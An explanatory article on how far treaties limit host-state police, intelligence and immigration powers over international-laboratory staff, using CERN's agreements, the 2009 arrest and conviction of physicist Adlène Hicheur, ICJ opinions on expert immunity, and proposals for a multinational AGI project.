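# Host-state police and intelligence access to the staff of international laboratories

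## International laboratories, host states and the people who work there

An international laboratory is a research centre that several states create by treaty, fund together and govern through a common council. The best known is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory on the edge of Geneva. Such a laboratory has no territory of its own, so its buildings stand on the land of a host state, and its staff rent flats, drive, cross borders and make phone calls under that state's laws. The host's police may arrest a scientist whom another member state trained and pays. Its intelligence services may also take an interest in that scientist, and its immigration office may have a say in whether he or she can live nearby.

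Treaties limit only some of a host state's police and intelligence powers over the staff of international laboratories. The extent of those limits became a practical question in 2009, when French police arrested Adlène Hicheur, a physicist who worked at CERN. The question matters again to people who want governments to build advanced artificial intelligence together, because a joint project would also have to be located in some country.

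### Why states grant immunity

The main reason for the immunities is to keep an organisation independent of any one member, as CERN's Legal Counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained in an interview for CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. Without them, a state where the organisation works could choose which of its people get work permits, restrict the entry of others, and tax its income. The other members would bear that tax, because the income comes from their contributions. Immunity from national courts also protects the organisation's independence. In return, CERN has to offer other remedies. Its personnel bring claims against it before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and independent experts appointed by both sides decide its disputes with contractors.

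CERN's founders had a similar worry about individuals when they wrote the 1953 treaty, available in a revised edition as the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971). Under Article VI, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments may not try to influence them in their work. These rules would be hard to uphold if a government could prosecute an employee over an official decision it disliked. But the Convention itself grants no immunity. It leaves that to agreements between CERN and each member state, which are to grant such privileges and immunities, "if any", as the two sides think necessary. Any protection a CERN employee has therefore depends on CERN's agreement with the state concerned, and may differ from one state to another.

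A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and its host state that sets the organisation's legal status where it has its seat or installations. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and another, the Status Agreement, with France in 1965. CERN and France revised the Status Agreement in 1972.

Four more terms come up often. Functional immunity protects a person from legal process only for acts done in the exercise of official duties. It covers a purchasing officer for signing a CERN contract, but not for committing a burglary. Personal inviolability, which diplomats have, is much stronger because it protects a person from arrest and detention whatever the act. Inviolability of premises means that police and other public authorities may not enter the organisation's site without its consent. Waiver is the organisation's decision to lift an immunity so that a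 court or the police can proceed. The organisation decides because the immunity exists for its benefit, not the employee's. Gröniger-Voss told the CERN Bulletin that if a state asked CERN to lift someone's immunity in a criminal case, the laboratory would consider only its own interest.

All of these appear together in CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), so it is the handiest text for learning the vocabulary, but it is easy to misuse. CERN's members negotiated it because of customs trouble during the building of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. More than twenty firms in some ten countries made parts for its 1,232 large magnets, and the parts kept crossing borders at a time when only the two host states had granted CERN any privileges. The Protocol extended similar privileges to CERN in the other member states. France and Switzerland never became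 parties, since their own agreements remained valid, and under Article 22 a host-state agreement prevails over the Protocol wherever the two conflict. The Protocol is therefore the wrong treaty for judging an arrest in France. The parties also do not all accept it on equal terms. Sweden joined only in 2020, with a reservation about the privileges and immunities of officials, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* entry shows.

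### CERN and its border

Senator Pierre-Christian Taittinger recounted CERN's founding in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972), written when the French Senate had to approve the revised Status Agreement. According to Taittinger, the first push came in December 1949, when the physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a European cultural conference in Lausanne. De Broglie wanted European countries to build together the research equipment that none could afford alone. Eleven states signed a provisional agreement in February 1952. Britain joined them the next year, and on 1 July 1953 the twelve concluded the Convention, which entered into force in September 1954.

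Article II of the CERN Convention confines the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A host state that wants to know what CERN has discovered can therefore wait for the paper. If its police or spies take an interest in a CERN physicist, the reason is more likely to be the person than the research. CERN's history therefore offers little evidence of how a host state behaves towards a laboratory whose findings are secret and worth stealing.

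CERN's first site covered 40 hectares at Meyrin, on the Swiss side of the French border. When CERN outgrew it, it could expand only into France. France added 40 hectares in 1965 for a symbolic rent. In 1971, when it agreed to take part in building a new underground accelerator, it undertook to provide another 411 hectares, compared with 70 from Switzerland. In a 1965 convention, the two states agreed that each would apply its own laws and regulations on its part of the site, so a physicist walking between buildings may pass from Swiss law to French law. By 1972 so much of CERN's activity was moving into France that, as Taittinger reported, it seemed logical to give the organisation an appropriate legal status throughout French territory and no longer only on the land it leased.

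### The people at the laboratory

The preamble to CERN's Staff Rules distinguishes the personnel CERN employs, who build and run the installations, from the scientists it hosts, who use the installations and work for someone else. CERN calls both groups "members of the personnel". Users belong to the second group. They are visiting scientists paid by a university or national institute. According to CERN, some visitors stay for a seminar and others for months or years.

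The figures below for staff, fellows and users are for 31 December 2025 and come from CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The number of contractors' workers comes from a personnel count on 1 November 2009, a few weeks after Hicheur's arrest (CERN, 2009).

| Group | Tie to the organisation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General | Chief executive and legal representative, whom the Council appoints | 1 |
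| Employed staff | Hold a CERN contract and draw a CERN salary | 2,575 full-time equivalents on the CERN budget |
| Fellows and graduates | Hold temporary CERN posts, usually early in a career | 1,235 |
| Users | Work at the laboratory for another institute | 12,639 |
| Contractors' workers | Work on the site for a private firm | 3,092 (in 2009) |
| State representatives | Sit on the Council for their governments | At most two per member state |

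CERN has nearly five users for every full-time post on its budget, though the staff figure measures paid working time rather than headcount. In 2009 the ratio was about four to one, with 9,484 users and 2,374 staff members. A user has immunity only if the relevant treaty's definition of "official" covers them. For contractors' workers, France, Switzerland and CERN needed a separate agreement on which law applies to firms whose services cross the border inside the site. CERN lists this agreement among its fundamental texts.

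In the same 2009 count, CERN recorded the residence of 2,369 staff members, of whom 1,843 lived in France and 526 in Switzerland. Almost four in five therefore worked for an organisation with its seat in Geneva but lived where the French police have jurisdiction. The treaty's protection of the laboratory does not extend to private homes, because they are not part of the organisation's premises.

### What a host state can do

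Immunities mainly limit the powers of police and courts, which can search, arrest, charge, try and imprison people. Each of these steps leaves a record, and the organisation can contest the step by invoking an immunity. If no immunity applies, the host state proceeds as it would against any other resident.

An intelligence officer who listens to a researcher's calls, or invites her for coffee and asks about her colleagues, starts no legal process, so she cannot invoke immunity from it. Other treaty rules are more relevant. In the Status Agreement, for instance, France accepted the inviolability of CERN's official correspondence. But a breach of such a rule is hard to prove when the operation is designed to go unnoticed. Both the Status Agreement and the 2004 Protocol also contain a security clause, an article that preserves the state's right to take measures for its own security.

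The third power is administrative control of entry and residence. It attracts less attention than arrest, but a refused permit can also end someone's work at a laboratory. In Article III of the Convention, CERN's founders promised to make the exchange of scientists easier, but in the same sentence they kept the right to apply their national laws on who may enter, live in or leave their territory. States that later joined the 2004 Protocol agreed to exempt officials and their households from immigration restrictions to the extent usual for international organisations, though they need not do so for their own nationals or permanent residents. Before this exemption, according to the CERN Bulletin interview, CERN took telephone calls from its own people stuck at border posts.

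### Proposals for a multinational AGI project

In a multinational AGI project, several states would work together to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its advocates want to replace a race between companies or countries with one supervised effort. They disagree a good deal about who would join and who would control it, and they have written very little about the legal position of the people who would work there.

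"CERN for AI" is a loose label for the idea of pooling money, machines and talent for AI in a shared institution, as Europe did for particle physics. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), note that earlier writers often took either CERN or the Manhattan Project, the American atomic-bomb programme of the Second World War, as the closest analogue. The two models take opposite approaches to secrecy. A faithful copy of CERN would have a headquarters agreement, functional immunity for employees and many visiting users. It would also have a duty to publish, which hardly anyone who fears the theft of a dangerous AI system would accept.

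*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would concentrate equipment as CERN does, but without CERN's openness. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power, and a treaty would ban everyone else from doing so. It would work in a single, heavily guarded facility, although the paper allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a less secure alternative. Researchers would work in separate compartments and undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties that include prison, and non-compete clauses would bind them after they left.

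Hausenloy and colleagues are unusually specific about location. They want a politically and geographically neutral site and offer Singapore as an example, citing its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. They do not discuss immunities or a headquarters agreement. This omission matters most for the threat to imprison leakers. An international consortium would have no criminal courts or jails of its own unless states created them, so a state would have to prosecute, most obviously the host. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not say who would run the background checks. As a precedent for the checks, they mention that CERN scientists who handle classified information need a SECRET-level clearance. They give no source for this, and it seems inconsistent with CERN's Convention, which rules out military work and requires publication.

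*Taking control* (2023), a second statement of the same plan, calls for security clearances and for hiring researchers from around the world. These are hard to combine because a clearance normally requires a government to investigate someone's past, and no single government is well placed to investigate people from every country.

The newest of these plans borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to own and run a global satellite communications system. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than CERN because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the comparison into a plan with a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries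 essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Both this note and its companion, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), carry a warning that there are no current plans to continue the line of research they belong to.

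The Forethought plan discusses hosting only in relation to machines. Half the computing power would be on American soil, and the author worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. As safeguards, the plan proposes switches that the leaders of every founding member could use to shut the centres down, and encryption of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and are enough to copy it. Each founding member would hold a part, and unlocking the whole would require the consent of two-thirds of them. The plan offers no comparable protection for staff. The draft treaty names no seat for the organisation and has no article on the legal status of its staff.

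Part of the explanation may be that the organisation would employ few of the researchers itself. It would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their engineers would be more like contractors' workers at CERN than CERN officials, and unless the treaty gave them some further status, they would be subject to the ordinary law of the country they worked in. Among the threats that other governments could use to get Washington to negotiate, the plan lists a ban on their own citizens working for AI projects based in the United States. This is the plan's one means of control over people that does not depend on territory.

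## The arrest and conviction of Adlène Hicheur

Adlène Hicheur was 32 when French police arrested him in October 2009. He was born in Algeria and moved to France at age two, according to Terrorism Monitor's *Al Qaeda’s Nuclear Scientist?* (2009), and he held both nationalities. He earned his doctorate in particle physics at the University of Savoie in Annecy, did part of the research at Stanford, and later worked at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England. By 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher on a temporary contract at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL).

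Hicheur was employed by EPFL but worked on data from CERN, which calls such researchers users. Since 2003 he had analysed results for LHCb, one of the four major experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. LHCb studies how particles containing bottom quarks decay. Brumfiel's *Physicist working at CERN arrested* described his role as minor in a project of some 700 scientists from 52 institutions.

### How the surveillance began

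In early 2008 a message from al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM), the network's North African branch, reached the Élysée Palace, the office of President Nicolas Sarkozy. According to The Local's *French CERN nuke expert jailed for terror plot*, the message aroused the suspicions of the DCRI, then France's domestic intelligence service. Police began to monitor several email accounts, including Hicheur's.

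It is unclear how a message to the president led to a physicist's inbox. Terrorism Monitor, relying on the French daily Le Monde, instead traces the case to an American tip that surfaced on the margins of a separate inquiry into support networks for Afghan fighters. Both versions may be true, since a tip could have identified the email account and the message could have made it urgent to read, but that is a guess. The versions agree that the DCRI led the inquiry, which lasted about 18 months. A former interior minister compared the monitoring to "reading over someone's shoulder". The press reports do not name the email providers, so it is unknown whether any of this traffic crossed CERN's network.

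### What the emails said

The prosecution built its case on about 35 emails between Hicheur and a man calling himself Mustapha Debchi, whom investigators took to be an AQIM representative in Algeria. According to the court's official summary, which Dacey (2012) drew on in *Physicist convicted of terrorism leaves prison*, the two men exchanged the emails in 2008 and 2009, and Hicheur was on French territory when he wrote his.

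Debchi tried to persuade Hicheur to carry out a suicide bombing. Hicheur declined, but in one reply he suggested attacking the barracks of an elite battalion of Alpine troops at Cran-Gevrier, near Annecy, according to The Independent's *Ex-Cern physicist jailed for five years for terror plot*. Three of the battalion's companies had left for Afghanistan at the end of 2008, which may explain why he chose it. He also wrote of "possible objectives in Europe and particularly in France". When Debchi asked whether he was prepared to work in a unit that would become active in France, he replied, "The answer is of course YES".

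The court summary also mentions an offer to transfer between €5,000 and €8,000 to Debchi. It describes a folder on Hicheur's computer called AQMI.COMS, after the group's French initials. None of the passages the press quoted is about particle physics.

Hicheur was on sick leave with a herniated disc for much of this time. According to RNZ, a laboratory spokesman said colleagues had hardly seen him at work in 2009, though he kept in touch by email. Grabet (2010) reported in a Swiss newspaper that his six months' leave and a withdrawal of €13,000 had helped to arouse suspicion. His brother Halim said the money was for property in Algeria.

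### The arrest in Vienne

French officials gave conflicting accounts of how close Hicheur was to carrying out an attack. Physics Today's *Arrested physicist had online contact with al-Qaida branch* (2009), citing the British press, reported that the counterterrorism and intelligence services had concluded he was at the "intention or desire stage" of preparing an attack. It also cited an unnamed French official who said that his online exchange was vague and that nothing concrete was planned. A month later, according to Le Monde's *L'ingénieur du CERN soupçonné de terrorisme ciblait les chasseurs alpins* (2009), the head of the national police, Frédéric Péchenard, told reporters that the target had been chosen and that the police had to step in. But some people in the French security services thought the police had moved too early and might have driven Hicheur's contacts underground.

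On 8 October 2009 police and DCRI agents arrested Adlène and Halim Hicheur at the family home in Vienne, a town south of Lyon and more than 100 kilometres from CERN. They took away computers and other electronic media, according to *The Curious Case of Adlene Hicheur* (Stewart 2009). *French arrest physicist suspected of al-Qaida link* (Higgins 2009) reports that the operation was part of a French judge's inquiry and that police also searched the brothers' apartments. Police soon released Halim without charge.

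Physics Today's *CERN physicist remains in French jail without charge* (2011), a widely available digest of a New York Times article, wrongly says that Swiss police arrested Hicheur and handed him over to France. If they had, the case would depend on CERN's agreement with Switzerland and on extradition. But Higgins reported the day after the arrest that it took place in Vienne, and *Terror suspect connected to Cern project*, from the Swiss public broadcaster's Swissinfo, attributed it to French police. Physics Today's later digest, *Physicist still in French prison after two years* (2011), also places the arrest in his French home town.

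### Two and a half years in Fresnes

On 12 October Christophe Teissier, an anti-terrorism judge in Paris, placed Hicheur under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). In serious French cases an investigating judge gathers the evidence, and at this step the judge formally names a suspect and the suspected offence but does not yet send anyone to trial. Some English-language reports therefore described Hicheur as charged, while others described him as imprisoned for more than two years without charge. He knew the accusation from the first week, but did not learn whether he would face trial until after the judge closed the investigation in the autumn of 2011.

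He spent the time in Fresnes prison, near Paris, and was in hospital there for part of it because of his back. By April 2010 his lawyer had asked for his release five times, and the courts had refused each time. Grabet reports that the law allowed the courts to hold him for up to four years, while Dacey gives the limit as about two and a half.

Swiss federal prosecutors opened a separate inquiry at the end of October 2009 into support for a criminal organisation. It was against persons unknown, according to AFP's *Switzerland probes scientist's alleged terror ties* (2009), though a judicial source linked it to Hicheur's arrest. France also asked Switzerland for legal assistance.

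The Swiss closed their inquiry in the autumn of 2010 and stated that they had found no evidence of wrongdoing, though Dacey's *Particle physicist sentenced for terror plot* dates the announcement to January 2011. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to the emails. The Committee of Concerned Scientists, a group that defends researchers' human rights, described it as clearing Hicheur of wrongdoing connected with his work at CERN, which is narrower than full exoneration. The finding did not help him in France, where investigators extended his detention at about the time the Swiss inquiry ended.

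British agencies also examined his possible contacts in the United Kingdom, because he had worked at Rutherford Appleton and visited several universities. In November 2009 his case came up in Paris at a meeting of counterterrorism coordination centres from thirteen countries, though only France detained him.

### The French association offence

The accusation was *association de malfaiteurs en relation avec une entreprise terroriste*, or criminal association in relation to a terrorist undertaking. It is the central charge in French counterterrorism because it lets the state intervene before an attack. The offence consists of joining with others to prepare a harmful act, whereas ordinary criminal law mostly punishes people for committing or attempting one.

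Two people are enough to form the association, and they need not have chosen a date, obtained a weapon or carried out an attack. Grabet, a critic of how investigators used the law, writes that in practice intent or a mere relationship with a suspect group was enough. The penal code, however, requires at least one material act that shows the preparation, though this act can fall far short of an attempted attack.

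The reasoning in Hicheur's case was roughly that he and Debchi were the two members of the group, their emails were the agreement, and the named barracks and the offer of money made it look like preparation. The investigating magistrates wrote that he had "knowingly agreed" with Debchi to set up an operational cell for attacks in France and elsewhere in Europe. In their view, the exchange had gone beyond a debate about politics or religion.

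When the crime is an agreement, it matters a great deal who the other party is and what he intends. If a man discusses targets with a fantasist rather than a real AQIM organiser, it is much less clear what he has joined. Hicheur's lawyers therefore disputed who Debchi was, and Jean-Pierre Lees, a physicist who had supervised Hicheur, later criticised the court for not summoning Debchi.

Terrorism suspects also faced a harsher procedure than usual. Police could hold them for 96 hours, double the usual limit. They had to wait until the 72nd hour to see a lawyer, who had no access to the file. Pre-trial detention could then last for years, as Hicheur's did.

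TheBlaze's *CERN Scientist Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that French courts had convicted hundreds of people of criminal association over three decades. Hicheur's lawyer, Patrick Baudouin, thought his client's conviction was the first to rest solely on internet activity. That is a defence lawyer's claim, but it fits the evidence, which consisted mostly of intercepted messages and material from Hicheur's computer and home.

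### Trial and sentence

The trial opened in Paris on 29 March 2012 and lasted two days. A week earlier, police had killed Mohamed Merah, a young Frenchman of Algerian descent who had murdered seven people in and around Toulouse. The two cases had no apparent connection, but Hicheur's supporters believed the murders hurt his defence.

The prosecutor, Guillaume Portenseigne, called Hicheur "a budding terrorist" who needed only one decisive meeting before he would act. He cited the emails as evidence of Hicheur's willingness to act and the literature from the Vienne house as evidence of his strength of belief. AFP's *French 'Big Bang' scientist denies terror plot* (2012) reports that he told the court the police had found "an incredible collection of documents in favour of jihad". Portenseigne rejected the suggestion that Hicheur had not been lucid when he wrote the emails.

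Hicheur did not deny writing to Debchi. He testified that he had just left hospital, was taking morphine for his back and was going through a "turbulent" period. He conceded that some passages might be worrying, but said there was nothing behind them. On the literature, he said that reading a text does not mean approving of it and that investigators had left 99 per cent of his books behind. He also complained about the translations. His lawyers argued that he had never met Debchi, as TheJournal.ie's *CERN scientist jailed over terrorist plot* notes, and had never taken a concrete step towards violence.

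Hicheur's offer of money was the closest the prosecution came to showing a step beyond talk. The court summary treated the offer as financial support. Lees replied that investigators had gone through all of Hicheur's bank accounts without proving that he had sent any money. Both can be right, because the offence does not require a completed payment. The defence claimed that he had only exchanged words, though in the worst of them he named a target and accepted a role. That claim was therefore stronger as a criticism of the law than as an answer to the charge.

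On 4 May 2012 the court found him guilty and sentenced him to five years in prison, one of them suspended. The maximum sentence was ten years. He had already served almost two years and seven months, which left about seventeen months, but Baudouin expected time off for good behaviour to shorten that considerably.

Hicheur left prison on the night of 15 May, the day after the deadline for an appeal passed. Lees said Hicheur had considered appealing but decided against it because doing so would have kept him in prison for another eight months. No appeal court reviewed the conviction, and his decision not to appeal is weak evidence that he accepted it.

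### The response of CERN, EPFL and fellow physicists

CERN said in a public statement on 9 October 2009, the day after the arrest, that Hicheur "was not a CERN employee" and did his research under a contract with an outside institute. It said that his work had not brought him into contact with anything that could be used for terrorism, that none of CERN's research had potential for military application, and that it published all its results. It also said it was "providing the support requested by the French police". A spokeswoman, Renilde Vanden Broeck, added that he would have had access only to his own small experiment and not to the collider's tunnel. She said there was no sign of sabotage in the breakdown that had stopped the collider a year earlier.

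Much of this was meant to calm people down. The press was describing Hicheur as a nuclear physicist with links to al-Qaeda, and on 12 October CERN issued another release saying it did no research on nuclear power or nuclear weapons. Terrorism Monitor writes that CERN "admitted" in this release that Hicheur was an employee. That contradicts CERN's statement of three days earlier, and in November Swissinfo's *Swiss inquiry into Cern terror suspect underway* still described him as connected to CERN but not employed by it.

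EPFL was slower to react. Its spokesman, Jérôme Grosse, said at first that the university had received no official notice of the arrest and was still waiting for a name. A few days later someone closed off Hicheur's rooms at EPFL, according to the catalogue summary of a press cutting, *Le physicien du Cern lié à Al-Quaida est inculpé à Paris* (2009). The summary does not say whether the police or the university closed them. EPFL is a public university in Lausanne, Switzerland, where French police have no powers of their own, so they would have needed Swiss help to search it.

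Contemporary reports describe searches of the brothers' homes, but not of CERN's site, any office Hicheur used there or CERN's computers. Investigators may still have obtained material from the laboratory. CERN did not specify in its statement what support the police had requested, and an organisation can hand over records voluntarily without anyone entering its premises.

His colleagues were much less reserved than the institutions. By April 2010 Jack Steinberger, who shared the 1988 Nobel Prize in Physics, and three other scientists from CERN or EPFL had written to his lawyer in support of Hicheur, praising his physics and his care for his students. In November 2010 Lees sent the French Physical Society a letter of concern about the long detention, signed by 19 physicists, including Steinberger. An international committee of about 100 scientists wrote to the French authorities, including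 Sarkozy. By the time Hicheur was released, the committee had 342 members.

Concerned for Humanity, a staff club at CERN, recruited for that committee. In *Join the Comité International de Soutien à Adlène Hicheur*, its members called Hicheur "our colleague" and objected that no one had presented material proof against him. The club also sought backing from CERN's management, apparently without success. After the verdict, one member, Michael Dittmar, expressed only "very remote hopes" that a new French government might lead the management to a more open position.

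The protesters objected to the length of the detention, the leaks to the press and the thin evidence. Francesco Spano, a physicist at Royal Holloway in London, said he had struggled to find specific material facts behind the accusation. Many of Hicheur's supporters had not read the emails, as Dittmar said when he declined to comment on the verdict. Their objection to imprisoning someone for years before trial holds regardless of what Hicheur wrote. Their confidence in his innocence is weaker evidence, because they knew him through physics and the court was judging his private correspondence.

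### Brazil and house arrest

Hicheur moved to Brazil in 2013 to resume his career. LHCb and the director of EPFL had recommended him to the Brazilian Centre for Physical Research in Rio de Janeiro, according to The Wire. After a year there he became a visiting professor at the city's federal university.

In January 2016 Brazil's justice ministry disclosed that the federal police were secretly investigating Hicheur, as Lisboa (2016) reported. On 15 July Brazil deported him to France. The ministry cited the "national interest" and gave no details, according to Fox News' *Brazil deports Franco-Algerian nuclear physicist*. His university protested that the government had ignored his right to defend himself.

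The French police placed him under house arrest for six months at his parents' home in Vienne, where they had arrested him seven years earlier. According to a recent letter from the Committee of Concerned Scientists, he was then free to leave for Algeria but was banned from entering the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Both of CERN's host states belong to Schengen, so the ban keeps him away from the laboratory as effectively as a prison sentence would, without requiring a new conviction.

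### Did France arrest him "despite immunities"?

Nobody reported that Hicheur claimed immunity, that CERN invoked it for him, or that France asked CERN to waive it. People sometimes describe the arrest as having happened despite CERN's immunities, but the record contains no sign that an immunity stood in the way or that France overrode one.

Hicheur could claim little protection through CERN. He was not on its payroll, and whether its agreement with France covers users at all is a separate question. Even an employed physicist could hardly have relied on functional immunity, because discussing an attack on a barracks with a supposed AQIM organiser falls outside a physicist's duties. The police arrested him at his family's house, where the inviolability of CERN's premises did not apply, and only personal inviolability would have prevented the arrest.

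France's powers over Hicheur owed little to its role as a host state. He was a French citizen with family in France, he wrote the emails on French soil, and the supposed target was a French barracks. His job at CERN brought him to the Franco-Swiss border region, but his ties to France were much older.

The case is still evidence that a state hosting an international laboratory can read a researcher's email for 18 months and then keep him in prison for years without sending an officer onto the site. The laboratory may have no legal ground to object and may choose to help. Switzerland, CERN's other host, closed its inquiry without finding wrongdoing, but this did not restrain France.

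The prosecution was about a suspected attack, and nothing in the reports suggests that the DCRI wanted to learn about CERN's research, so the case does not show how a host state might spy on a laboratory. It also did not force CERN to choose between protecting an employee and cooperating with the police, a choice it would face if a staff member were prosecuted over an official decision.

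## Who has immunity, for which acts, and who decides

To stop Adlène Hicheur's prosecution with CERN's immunities, his lawyers would have had to show that a treaty covered him and that the charge concerned an official act. If they had failed on either point, or if CERN had waived the immunity, the French courts could have gone ahead as they did.

CERN's immunity rules are in its 2004 Protocol, its 1955 headquarters agreement with Switzerland (the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne*), and the French Status Agreement as revised in 1972. The three texts are very similar but define the people they protect differently, which matters most for users.

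### The people the treaties cover

The Protocol has the widest definition of "officials". Article 1(d) defines them as the "members of personnel" under CERN's own Staff Rules, so the class can grow or shrink when CERN amends its rules, without a new treaty. CERN counts visiting scientists as well as employees as members of the personnel, so a user is an official under the Protocol. CERN seems to read its position in the host states the same way. In slides on its governance, CERN (2017) listed users alongside guest professors, apprentices and students, and claimed immunity from jurisdiction for "CERN and its personnel" under both the Protocol and the host-state agreements.

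But in France and Switzerland the host-state agreements apply instead of the Protocol, so a user arrested there has to rely on those agreements.

A foreign CERN user who holds a special French residence permit probably has functional immunity in France. According to Taittinger, articles XI to XIV of the French agreement set out the immunities of "members of the personnel" and of state representatives, and the 1972 revision took account of the Swiss rules to avoid awkward differences. A later CERN notice, *Documents issued by the french ministry of foreign affairs and international development*, describes special residence permits for members of the personnel who are neither French nor long-term residents. The permits certify that their holders have immunity from legal process "in the discharge of their duties". CERN does not normally use "members of the personnel" for employees alone, but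 the phrase may have had a narrower meaning in 1972 than it has in today's Staff Rules.

The Swiss position is harder to determine. Article 16 of the 1955 agreement gives functional immunity to CERN's "officials and experts". Article 12, which eases entry and residence, extends to anyone CERN invites, whatever their nationality. The negotiators evidently had visitors in mind, yet article 16 covers them only if they count as experts, a term the agreement does not define. A doctoral student who analyses collision data for her own university fits the term badly, unlike a specialist whom CERN asks to review the design of a magnet. Switzerland's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) applies to people who act in an official capacity even temporarily, so a short stay does not in itself rule out immunity. But the ordinance makes the extent of immunity depend on the category of staff, so a user must still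 belong to a category that Switzerland recognises.

A host state has to know who has immunity in order to respect it, so it holds a register of the laboratory's staff and where they live. Under article 19 of the 1955 agreement, the Swiss foreign ministry issues each CERN official an identity card to show to any federal, cantonal or communal authority. CERN regularly sends the ministry a list of its officials and their families, with each person's date of birth, nationality, Swiss address and category of post. The other member states receive no such list under this agreement.

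Contractors' workers fall outside all of this, because a contract between CERN and their employer does not turn them into officials or experts.

As a user, Hicheur belonged to the other group. He may well have had functional immunity in France for his work on LHCb, though not for his emails to Debchi.

### Official acts

Article 10(1) of the Protocol protects officials from legal process for what they do, say or write "in the exercise of their functions and within the limits of their duties". The second condition narrows the protection. An administrator who approves a payment is exercising her functions, but she may have exceeded the limits of her duties if she had no authority to approve it. Article 16 of the Swiss agreement has only the first condition, so its immunity covers slightly more mistaken acts.

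This immunity continues after the person leaves CERN. It does not make the act lawful. If an official report contains a criminal libel, for example, a prosecutor may still be unable to bring its author to court.

The Protocol makes an exception to immunity for driving, even if the official is on the way to a meeting. Article 16 of the Swiss agreement contains no such exception, but CERN tells personnel of every grade, on its guidance page *Privileges and immunities*, that national traffic laws apply to them and that they should pay their speeding fines.

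Neither treaty gives ordinary officials personal inviolability. The negotiators could have granted something close to it, as they did for state representatives in article 9 of the Protocol, which expressly protects them from arrest and detention while they are on CERN business. Article 10, which covers officials, contains no such protection. The Swiss agreement makes the same distinction between articles 14 and 16. Police who suspect a CERN engineer of assault can therefore arrest her at home. An arrest over an official act ought to count as legal process, which the treaties bar for such acts, but someone must first establish that the act was official, and the engineer may be detained in the meantime.

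The Director-General has much broader immunity. Article 12 of the Protocol grants him or her, while in office, the immunities of a diplomat of comparable rank, which also cover private acts. Article 15 of the Swiss agreement gives the Director-General, and senior officials in categories that CERN proposes and the Swiss government accepts, the immunities of senior staff at other international organisations in Switzerland.

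Nationality matters less than one might expect. Article 10(3) of the Protocol allows a state to refuse several benefits to its own nationals and permanent residents:

- duty-free import of furniture
- exemption from immigration rules
- help with repatriation in a crisis
- currency and customs facilities

The list does not include immunity for official acts or the inviolability of official documents. The Swiss agreement similarly reserves tax and immigration benefits for foreigners (article 17) but gives everyone functional immunity (article 16). This fits the purpose of the immunity, because an official's own government can affect her family, her pension and her next job, and so often has the most influence over her. However, article 12(2) lets a state withhold diplomatic status from a Director-General who is its own citizen.

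### Who decides that an act was official

Neither the Protocol nor the Swiss agreement names anyone to decide whether an act was official. The national court hearing the case will usually face the question first, and CERN can give the court its opinion. If CERN and the state cannot settle their disagreement, either may take it to three arbitrators under article 18 of the Protocol or article 28 of the Swiss agreement. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose the chair. If the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chair, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The accused cannot start an arbitration, and neither text requires the criminal court to wait for the result.

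The best guidance comes from two opinions that the ICJ, the United Nations' main court, gave about human rights experts working for the UN. Both concern section 22 of the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, which covers "experts on missions", people who carry out a task for the UN without being on its staff. They are the UN's nearest equivalent to CERN's users and experts, but section 22 gives them immunity from arrest, which CERN's own physicists do not have.

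Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report on human rights and youth for a UN sub-commission when his government stopped him from travelling to Geneva to present it. Romania argued that rapporteurs, whose work is occasional, were not experts on missions. Even if they were, it said, their immunities began only when they set out on a journey for the UN, and at home covered only what they did or said for the mission. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1989), the Court unanimously disagreed. It held that section 22 applies throughout a mission, whether or not the expert travels, and that an expert can invoke it against his own state unless that state has made a valid reservation.

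Romania had also objected to the ICJ's hearing the matter. Under the 1946 convention, disputes between the UN and a member go to the Court, whose opinion is then binding, but Romania had entered a reservation to that clause. The Court answered that the UN had asked for an ordinary advisory opinion, which does not need the state's consent and does not bind it. The Ceaușescu government fell about a week later, before it was clear whether Romania would follow the opinion.

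The case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, bears more directly on who decides. He was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers when he gave an interview about Malaysian courts to a legal magazine in 1995. Companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur. The UN Secretary-General stated in a note that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate with the court that omitted this finding and left the judge to decide whether the immunity applied. The High Court treated the Secretary-General's note as a non-binding opinion and let the case continue, and the higher courts did not stop it.

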